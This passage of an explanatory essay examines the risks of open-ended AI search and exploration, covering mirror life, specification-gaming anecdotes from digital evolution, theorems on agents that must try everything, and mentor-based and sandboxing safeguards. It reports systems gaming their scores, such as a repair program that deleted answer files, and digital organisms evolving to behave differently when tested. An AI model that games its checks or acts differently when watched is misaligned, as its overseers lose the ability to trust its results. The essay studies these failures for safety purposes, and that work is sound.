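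In September 2025, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject. Speakers quoted in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) said that significant evidence about the threat was lacking, and they disagreed about how the immune system would respond. Experiments on individual mirror molecules could provide some of this evidence. But *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British expert meeting: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being."

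Making the organism to test this could itself cause the disaster. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism is made, because containing it may be impossible.

The response so far has mostly been statements and meetings. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds science, said it would not support attempts to create mirror organisms. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar, which opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UK's public research funder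 only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The discussion widened in 2026 but produced little law. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) acknowledged that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that participants at two symposia in Japan accepted the need for safety management but wanted a framework based on evidence and open discussion. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses.

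There is more agreement about which research to restrict. In a brief publicised by the United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". Most proposals would therefore let research on mirror-molecule drugs continue. Restraint would then sacrifice much less useful work than if the useful and dangerous work were the same.

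Events have not shown whether the warning about mirror life is right or a false alarm. If it is right, people foresaw the danger in time, although many of those who had considered the idea earlier had missed it.

### Surprises from digital evolution

Most engineering uses of digital evolution are directed searches, in which the program breeds from the candidates with the best scores. Other experiments use no score, and the candidates compete for memory or processing time.

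*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about unexpected results, drawn from 90 submissions by researchers in this field. Some are about flaws in the score, and others are about bugs in the software, solutions better than anyone had hoped for, or unplanned resemblances to living things.

One team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with damaged legs. In a simulator, they used a program to search for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the program found a solution, and a video showed the robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows.

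Another program was supposed to repair faulty software. It scored each candidate repair by how closely the repaired software's output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although the software was plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code treated the missing answers as a perfect match for every candidate.

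In a more troubling case, Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed flat for a while and then began to rise, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, so many passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each organism's line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

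The test removed mutants when it detected their speed, so the only fast mutants left were ones whose speed it could not detect. The organisms did not intend to deceive him.

Most of these surprises were harmless, and often funny, because they happened in simulations, where there was little to hurt. The file deletion happened on a real computer but did little damage. In other cases, the result was harmless only because somebody checked it before using it. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship, and it soon produced nearly perfect scores. The software applied a braking force so large that it exceeded the largest number the simulator could store, and the simulator recorded it as zero, so using the software on a real ship could have killed the pilot.

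### Why the cases give no rate

Lehman and colleagues call their collection of 90 stories a "greatest hits". They suggest a survey to find out how often such surprises happen, which the collection can't show because researchers whose programs did what they expected had no story to send, and nobody counted how many experiments the stories came from.

The human cases have the same limitation. They became famous because they were alarming, so they don't show how often comparable research leads to such accidents. The mousepox result could be one accident in 1,000 comparable projects or one in a million.

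A list of famous cases leaves out any dangerous finding whose danger nobody has noticed, and it tends to leave out false alarms. For example, Brackmann and colleagues recall early fears that 3D printing would give people the equipment to make chemical and biological weapons. Those fears haven't come true in the way people expected.

Lehman and colleagues warn that people who already know a result overestimate how predictable it was. A reader who knows about the mousepox deaths may feel that a competent virologist should have expected them, and perhaps one would have. The cases still show that capable people can miss a danger in their own work, even one the rest of their field can understand once somebody points it out.

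### Would anyone notice a danger they could not follow?

Jackson and Ramshaw could see that their virus had overcome the vaccine without knowing how. An overseer could likewise notice that an idea was dangerous without understanding it, provided somebody ran a test that revealed the harm.

To see the danger for smallpox, people had to know what the modification was and that the mouse virus and smallpox were related. Suppose a machine had altered the mouse virus in a way no virologist could interpret. The machine's overseers would have known that the mice died, but they would have had much less idea whether the same change would work in smallpox. A terrorist would have been equally ignorant, but that offers only a little protection, because people can follow a recipe without understanding why it works.

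Tests can also miss important problems. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that could tell two signals apart perfectly. Some of its components had no connection to the main circuit, yet it worked less well when he disabled them, apparently because it relied on a subtle electromagnetic effect. It also worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, so a test there would have revealed no problem.

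Ekins and Urbina knew their list was dangerous because they had asked the program for poisons, and because the list included VX and other known weapons. They would have had less evidence of danger if they had been looking for medicines and the program had produced only unfamiliar molecules. A molecule that poisoned people in a way not covered by the program's data might have received a low toxicity score.

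The danger of mirror life would have been the hardest to notice without understanding the idea. No mirror organism existed to test, so people could find the danger only by reasoning about it, which took specialists in immunology and ecology as well as people who knew how to build cells. It took more than a decade, even though anyone can state the idea in a sentence. If none of those specialists could follow an idea, they would have nothing to reason from and could test it only by building it.

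## Can a system try everything without eventually causing a disaster?

A system that tries literally everything will eventually cause a disaster if one stays within its reach. This has been proved for agents, which are programs that choose actions and receive rewards. An agent can do better by asking a trusted overseer, or mentor, what to do before it acts, and later theorems give conditions under which it can stay safe while asking less and less. New ideas make two of those conditions harder to meet.

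Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is "ergodic", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. For example, a chess program that loses can start a new game. In an ergodic environment every mistake is reversible, so an agent can learn by trying every option and keeping what works.

### What it means to become optimal

At each step, an agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its policy is the rule that turns the history so far, written $h_{<t}$, into the next action. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on:

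$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ is the weight the agent gives it, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the best value any policy could reach from the same point.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards of long-run success. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class,

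$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. Suppose one lever pays out two thirds of the time and another one third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1, but a weakly optimal agent can keep going back to the worse lever forever, provided it does so rarely enough as time goes on.

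Both standards penalize past mistakes very little, because they compare the agent's value with the best policy's value from the same history. An agent that has fallen down a well is compared with the best policy for an agent at the bottom of the well. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, points out that every policy becomes asymptotically optimal once the agent is in a trap with no exit, and advises readers to take the criterion "with a grain of salt".

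### The theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They considered agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. If the real environment contains no "heaven", then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

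A heaven is a course of action whose value approaches 1, which means nearly perfect rewards forever. An agent that found one could stick to it and stop exploring. The "No Heaven" assumption still allows perfect rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future the agent cares about.

An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable kind of situation in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible". A disaster whose probability shrinks towards zero counts as inaccessible, but it may still happen. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that the agent has opportunities to cause during a lasting share of its time.

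The title refers to the agent's own destruction, but $E$ can also be harm to other people. An event is a set of possible histories, such as all the histories that a particular person would describe as a massacre after reading them. The theorem can cover a harm only if it shows up in the agent's actions, observations or rewards. If an agent poisons a river and never receives news from downstream, the theorem can cover pouring the poison but not the deaths.

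Making an event inaccessible to a system can be good or bad, depending on the event. Cohen and colleagues call an advanced agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because almost anything powerful enough to be useful could also be used for that. But people would be glad to put a massacre out of an agent's reach. Parents similarly arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Engineers can remove dangerous options from a system's reach, although this also limits what the system can discover.

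Leike (2016) showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might hide a high reward. The 2020 theorem extends this reasoning from traps to any event.

### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 20 times, always with poor results. Now imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st press, which brings perfect rewards for ever. A computer could calculate this world's behaviour, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. Before the 21st press, the agent has no evidence to distinguish the two worlds.

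If the agent never presses the button again, it keeps missing out on a value of 1 in the second world. Its own value doesn't approach 1, because the real world contains no heaven and the two worlds have looked the same so far. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee, so the agent has to press a 21st time. The same argument applies to the 22nd press and every later one.

The button can be any plan that a computer could carry out, of any length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. The theorem follows because, if a plan causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of avoiding $E$ through $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

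As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he thought it very unlikely and didn't test it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

If the agent's actions consist of typing characters, the lemma implies that it will eventually type every finite text, because typing any given text is a plan. Those texts include the recipe for every poison. Random typing would eventually produce them too. The nonsense surrounding the recipes would protect a human reader, but not a laboratory robot that makes whatever it receives instructions for.

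### Does the theorem apply to real systems?

Nobody can build the agent that the theorem describes, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no asymptotically optimal agent for this kind of general environment is computable, even if the environments are deterministic. The known examples are mathematical ideals. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

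Few sensible people would ask for this guarantee, also because it requires good performance even in a world that punishes the first 20 presses of a button and rewards the 21st. In a forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen himself calls the result "nothing too surprising". He concludes that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should have a trusted person or other entity do it instead.

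The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that a designer cannot guarantee both that a system will eventually find the best policy in every possible environment and that it will never cause a disaster that remains accessible. The last step of the proof applies much more widely, to any system that keeps returning to an option with a fixed chance of disaster. Such a system will eventually cause the disaster, whether or not it is optimal at anything.

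### How soon does the disaster come?

An agent might try to escape by exploring less and less. Suppose the chance of disaster at step $t$ is $1/t$, starting at $t=2$, because the agent picks one fatal option with that probability. Its chance of surviving to step $n$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac1n.$$

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. The agent becomes more cautious at every step, and its chance of survival still tends to zero.

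If the chance of disaster is $1/t^2$ instead, the survival probability is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which never falls below one half. But the agent doesn't know in advance which options are fatal, so it has to be equally cautious with the good ones. At this rate, it has an even chance of never trying a given option at all, and it is certain to try it only finitely many times. The guarantee requires infinitely many tries, so the agent has bought its safety by giving up the guarantee.

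If no single step is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the chances of disaster at each step add up to a finite number. For example, the total is finite if the chance of disaster at step $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, but infinite if it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and the wait may be extremely long. In the last column below, the agent still explores with probability $1/t$, but only one exploration in 100 is fatal.

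| Steps | Survival if the risk is $1/t$ | Survival if the risk is $1/t^2$ | Survival if the risk is $1/(100t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% | 87% |

The last column also tends to zero, but it takes about $10^{30}$ steps to fall to one half. At a billion steps per second, that would take thousands of times the age of the universe. So a proof that something happens eventually is weak evidence that it will happen soon.

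A system that looks for novelty has less reason than these agents to repeat an option. But it tries many different options, and each may carry its own risk. If each new option has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, a system that tries a million of them has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster, and one that tries ten million has a 0.005% chance.

### Agents that stop exploring

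Some agents give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality for good reasons. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring if it expects further exploration to reduce its reward.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but has a one-half probability of never giving a reward of 1. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

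Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103, about 99%. Even on generous assumptions, another try is worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore stops trying action 1 and will never find out if it begins to give rewards at step 150.

The example involves only lost rewards, but the same calculation can keep an agent away from a cliff. Whether it does so in time depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that starts out confident that cliffs are harmless will jump, even if its calculation is correct.

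### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The mentor might be a person or an older program that people trust.

Mentee decides when to hand control to the mentor by estimating how much it would learn. For bursts of every length, it calculates how much it expects the mentor's actions to change its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's habits. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.

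If Mentee doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes, the probability that it hands over to the mentor tends to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The probability tends to zero because Mentee begins with finite uncertainty. If it kept handing over with, say, a 10% probability, it would keep gaining information for ever, but there is only a finite amount to gain. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's because its predictions about the mentor's way of acting become accurate. If that way were better than its own, Mentee would notice and change.

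The team tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal designs, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, and handed only about 7% of its steps over to it. The test favored Mentee, because the mentor already knew where the traps were.

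Cohen and colleagues explicitly claim safety only for Mentee's exploration. Mentee may still cause a disaster by taking an action that it wrongly believes to be good. The comparison with the mentor is lenient in the same way as asymptotic optimality, because it starts from whatever situation Mentee has ended up in. If Mentee has wrecked the laboratory, for example, it only has to do as well as the mentor would from that point on.

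### When can an agent stop asking?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied the danger more directly in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent faces a situation $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred.

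The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs. A surgical robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal error in each operation has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 operations without one. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. They want the expected regret to tend to zero as $T$ grows, and also the share of steps on which the agent asks.

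An agent can ask less only if an answer in one situation helps in another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", which means that for some number $L$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the agent uses advice about $x'$ in situation $x$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

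Even this isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. So there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Their construction places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. Each section has one safe action out of two, chosen independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. Local generalization limits the risk of each mistake, because the danger must fall to zero at the border between sections. But the risk accumulates over many mistakes. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, with $L=1$. At least 9,900 sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore makes about 495,000 mistakes,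 each with an average risk of one in 40,000. The chance of surviving them all is about four in a million.

The agent could survive this particular problem by asking once in each section, which takes only 10,000 questions. But narrower sections would make a worse problem. As long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, somebody can choose a number of sections between the two.

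The mentor's behaviour is usually less arbitrary than this. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor follows one of 1,024 rules. It can guess by majority vote among the rules that still fit the mentor's answers. Each wrong guess that the mentor corrects eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the agent makes at most ten such mistakes. A family of rules is learnable in this sense if the number of mistakes has a limit, and some infinite families are learnable. Others are learnable if the situations the agent faces are not too adversarial.

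For learnable families, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm under which both the expected regret and the rate of asking the mentor tend to zero. The agent mostly follows the rules that have best matched the mentor's answers, and occasionally asks at random to update the rules' scores. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor showed it the action it is about to take. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one, so the total risk becomes small.

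### Earning rewards in an irreversible world

An agent could often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, but people want more from it than safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, covers agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where their actions have permanent effects.

A choice between two actions illustrates the difficulty. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which beforehand. It may miss the high rewards if it won't take the risk, and it may be stuck with the low ones if it does. A mentor who takes the right action solves the problem in one step.

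Here the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so if the agent takes the wrong action at the start, every reward it loses afterwards counts against it. This is a stricter standard than the one Mentee meets. Under the earlier assumptions, and with the same basic algorithm, the agent's loss per step compared with the mentor still tends to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. A wrong action can lose the agent at most all $T$ rewards, so if the total chance of taking one is $\delta$, the expected loss is at most about $\delta T$, or $\delta$ per step.

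The share of steps an agent spends asking questions can fall very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on this share after $T$ steps shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, the bound after a million steps is 3% for $n=1$, 53% for $n=10$ and 93% for $n=100$. With $n=10$, it would take $10^{44}$ steps for the bound to reach 1%. A real agent might need far fewer questions than these upper bounds allow. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and their algorithm as not ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

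### Why new ideas strain the similarity assumption

A self-directed system makes the asking problem worse because it keeps entering unfamiliar situations. The bound on the number of questions also grows with the $n$th power of the spread of situations the agent meets. If the spread doubles and $n$ is 10, the bound rises by a factor of about 1,000. A surgical robot may see most kinds of patient within a few years, but a system that seeks novelty looks for cases unlike its earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues made the related point in 2019 that programs that prove theorems or hold conversations may never return to the same state.

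It is also hard to tell which ideas are similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a reliable way to measure how far a new case is from the old ones, not the whole description. Even that is difficult, because perfect detection of unfamiliar cases is an unsolved problem.

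Measuring how far a new idea is from familiar ones requires knowing which differences matter before knowing what the idea does. Changing one character in a computer program can make it delete a whole disk instead of a folder. The mousepox researchers started with a familiar virus and a familiar aim, so their experiment would have seemed routine under a measure that ignored the crucial change.

An agent without a mentor can try to be cautious by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or act and risk an unlimited loss. The paper proves that if every situation is far from all the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile, though it can stay safe without learning by always abstaining.

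### Why new ideas strain the mentor

Guarantees that rely on a mentor are all relative to that mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe nine times out of ten, so would an agent with no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that a dangerous application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

A pilot can mentor an aircraft well because pilots usually know the safe action. Nobody has that kind of experience with an idea that is new to everyone. A chemist who sees an unfamiliar molecule may not know whether it is safe to make. A more capable AI system would help as a mentor only if people had reason to trust its answer.

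Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a very dangerous course of action because it is too complicated and strange to think of, even if the mentor wouldn't recognise it as dangerous. Their agent, Mentee, therefore asks the mentor to act rather than to judge its plans. An agent that explores only in this way avoids many dangers that nobody has identified. But it also gives up exploring anything that wouldn't occur to the mentor, and people run self-directed systems largely to get such ideas.

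The mentor could instead refuse every idea that they don't understand. An agent that learned this policy would be as safe as the mentor, but it would withhold unfamiliar medicines as well as unfamiliar poisons. A 2019 result by Kosoy, which Plaut and colleagues discuss, shows that in a world with finitely many states, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A mentor who refuses every unfamiliar idea has no chance of taking the best action when that action is to approve an unfamiliar medicine.

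Asking the mentor can also be dangerous. A mentor who has to decide whether to publish a formula must read it first, and once someone has read it, the sealed computer no longer offers protection. In these models, a question does no harm beyond taking some of the mentor's time, so they don't cover this risk.

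## How can the search be limited in practice, and what does that cost?

Designers can keep a search close to what people already know to be safe, or they can restrict what it can reach, such as equipment, networks and dangerous subjects. A system that stays close to the familiar will miss many of the ideas people built it to find. Cutting off access to equipment and networks sacrifices much less, and engineers know how to do it, but it does little to protect against an idea that becomes dangerous once somebody reads it. For open-ended systems, most of these limits are still proposals.

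### Staying near what is known to be safe

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour that people know to be safe. They point to safe Bayesian optimisation as one technique, which searches for the best setting when a bad trial could do damage. Yanan Sui and colleagues published a well-known version in 2015 and tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

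Suppose engineers want to run a bottling machine as fast as possible, but vibration above 10 units would break it. At a speed of 20 the vibration is 4, and they are confident that it rises by at most 0.5 for each extra unit of speed. Every speed up to 32 is therefore safe, because 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. They try 32 and measure a vibration of only 7, which makes every speed up to 38 safe. At 38 they measure 9, so they can go to 40, where they measure 9.8. The next step can be at most 0.4, so the search stalls.

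Real measurements are noisy, so the published method also uses a statistical model that gives each untried speed a range of plausible vibrations. It tries a speed only if the whole range is acceptable, and each result narrows the range for neighbouring speeds. The guarantee depends on the assumptions being correct. If a loose bolt makes the machine shake violently at exactly 35, a search that relies on the engineers' figure may try that speed and break the machine.

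The method can also miss the best answer. Many machines shake badly at one speed and run smoothly again above it. If this one is dangerous between 41 and 60 but runs smoothly at 70, the search will never reach 70, because it can't cross the speeds in between.

Good ideas can lie on the far side of such a gap. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game now famous for its 37th move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, quotes David Silver of DeepMind on why the move shocked people. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. A requirement to stay close to accepted human play would have excluded the move, even though the rules of Go allowed it.

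### Filling some niches and never others

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a test, called "selective discovery", of whether a search can find what people want without ever finding what they forbid. The test uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary program that divides the possibilities into niches and stores the best candidate so far for each one. The experimenter lists the wanted and forbidden niches, then decides which stored candidates the program should favour as parents. The search succeeds if it fills the wanted niches with high-scoring candidates and never finds a high-scoring candidate for a forbidden niche.

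For example, a program might evolve pictures, with lamp posts wanted and rifles forbidden. A picture of a walking stick could be a good parent for a lamp post, but it could also be a few mutations away from a rifle. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the search might use such relationships in meaning to avoid forbidden pictures. It would then miss any lamp posts that it could reach only through walking sticks.

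They also describe a simpler version, in which a program must discover as many new ways of behaving as it can without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is stricter in one respect, because a single crash is a failure, whereas the picture version tolerates a bad drawing of a rifle.

Ecoffet and colleagues reported no results from either version. Six years later, Sheth and colleagues still listed constrained exploration as a direction for research. Animal breeding offers some hope that people can steer an evolving population, since breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But Ecoffet and colleagues also mention an attempt to increase honey production that led to "killer bees". People released cane toads in Australia to solve an ecological problem, but the toads caused havoc and did not solve it.

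Even a perfect score on the benchmark would provide little evidence about unforeseen harm, because both lists exist before the search begins. A danger that nobody has thought of has no niche, so the program can evolve it without restriction.

The program that sorts candidates into niches can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model answer unsafely. Some of the evolved prompts also caused the scoring model to rate safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with useless prompts. In selective discovery, the opposite error would be worse, because a forbidden candidate could stay in the archive under a harmless label.

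### Limiting how much changes at once

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that limit how complex an artifact may be, or how much it may differ from the one before, so that the people who have to understand the system's work can keep up. They report no test of such a budget.

If each new program may change 1% of its parent's lines, 100 generations are enough to replace every line. A designer could instead measure each program's change from a fixed ancestor, much as Charles Ofria eventually did with the copying speed of his digital organisms. But then the search can never move far from its starting point, even by a safe route.

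A budget can also limit the number of artifacts, so that people have time to look at them. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, which evolves code to solve mathematical problems and needed about a million iterations to find a useful way to pack items into bins. A person who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need about 694 days. Most of those iterations presumably did not need a minute of review, so a sensible budget would count only the artifacts that the system keeps and builds on.

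Neither kind of budget would catch a dangerous idea that is short and simple. Mirror life fits in one sentence.

### Rules fixed in advance

Some rules are principles in ordinary language that a language model applies to its own plans, and others are code that blocks particular actions. Sheth and colleagues expect fixed rules to prevent certain kinds of failure, but accept that these rules can't cover every unsafe behaviour.

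People can forget a rule because it seems too obvious to write down. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnetic coils. Their controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists who ran the reactor had thought impossible. But it did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared that the strategy would eventually break the reactor and asked the team not to use it again.

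The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma, so the restriction did little harm. But nobody wrote the rule until the controller had strained the machine, because no human engineer would have used the coils that way. The reactor survived, but people could not count on surviving a similar mistake with a new pathogen.

Rules for software can also miss harmful effects. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a system that connects AI agents to laboratory instruments. A scanner checks all the code an agent submits for dangerous patterns, such as commands that start other programs. A scanner like this can't determine from the form of the code alone whether a permitted instrument setting will ruin the sample.

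The same system has three levels of permission. In "safe" mode, an agent can only read, for example by checking an instrument's state. In "unsafe" mode, it can also run code, but the experimenter has to approve each step. "Dangerous" mode approves everything automatically, and its designers intend it for simulations and well-understood settings. This arrangement is sensible for routine work, but a system that seeks novelty would keep leaving those settings, so the experimenter would have to approve nearly everything by hand.

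### Leaving dangerous subjects out

A model has more trouble producing something unlike anything in its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA sequence model released in 2025, therefore left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model did perform poorly on those viruses.

The protection was only partial. In 2025, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, and it regained some of the missing ability. Anyone who can download a model and obtain the missing data can try the same thing. A self-directed system with access to the internet might also look up what its developers left out.

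Exclusion works better against a system that finds something dangerous by accident than against a person determined to find it. But it depends on a list of dangers, which can be incomplete. A list of human diseases would have left out mousepox. Evo 2's much broader exclusion would have covered mousepox, but no list of dangerous organisms could have included mirror bacteria, which don't exist and which people worked out from knowledge of ordinary bacteria.

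Data about harm also help people avoid it. Without its toxicity data, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' program would have been harder to turn into a designer of nerve agents, but also worse at designing safe drugs. Similarly, a model trained without data on human viruses is less useful for developing vaccines.

### Simulation and isolation

A simulation lets a system make mistakes without damaging anything. Isolation keeps the system's code away from real equipment, other computers or the internet. Both act on the system's surroundings, so nobody has to predict its next idea.

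Isolation can fail simply because it isn't switched on. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests AI agents on a synthetic biobank, an artificial version of the large collections of biological samples and health records that medical researchers use. The agents' code ran in isolation in 536 of 540 trials and without it in the other four, so anyone who relies on isolation should check that it was on.

The main drawback of a simulation is that it differs from the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to arise when people move a result from simulation to reality. Testing that move on real robots is slow and expensive, so they suggest letting the system learn in one simulator and then trying its solutions in a more accurate one. With POET, for example, researchers could change some of the physical constants of the obstacle course and see which walkers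 fall over.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes got perfect scores in a simulator by applying a force too large for it to record. A second simulator that could store larger numbers would have exposed the problem. But a second simulator helps only where it differs from the first. If both leave out the temperature of the room, neither will show that a circuit works at only one temperature.

### The AI Scientist

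The AI Scientist's developers ran it with few limits and recorded what happened. The system comes up with ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the code to test them, and produces a paper for less than $15. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The AI Scientist* that it had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated its code from the rest of the computer.

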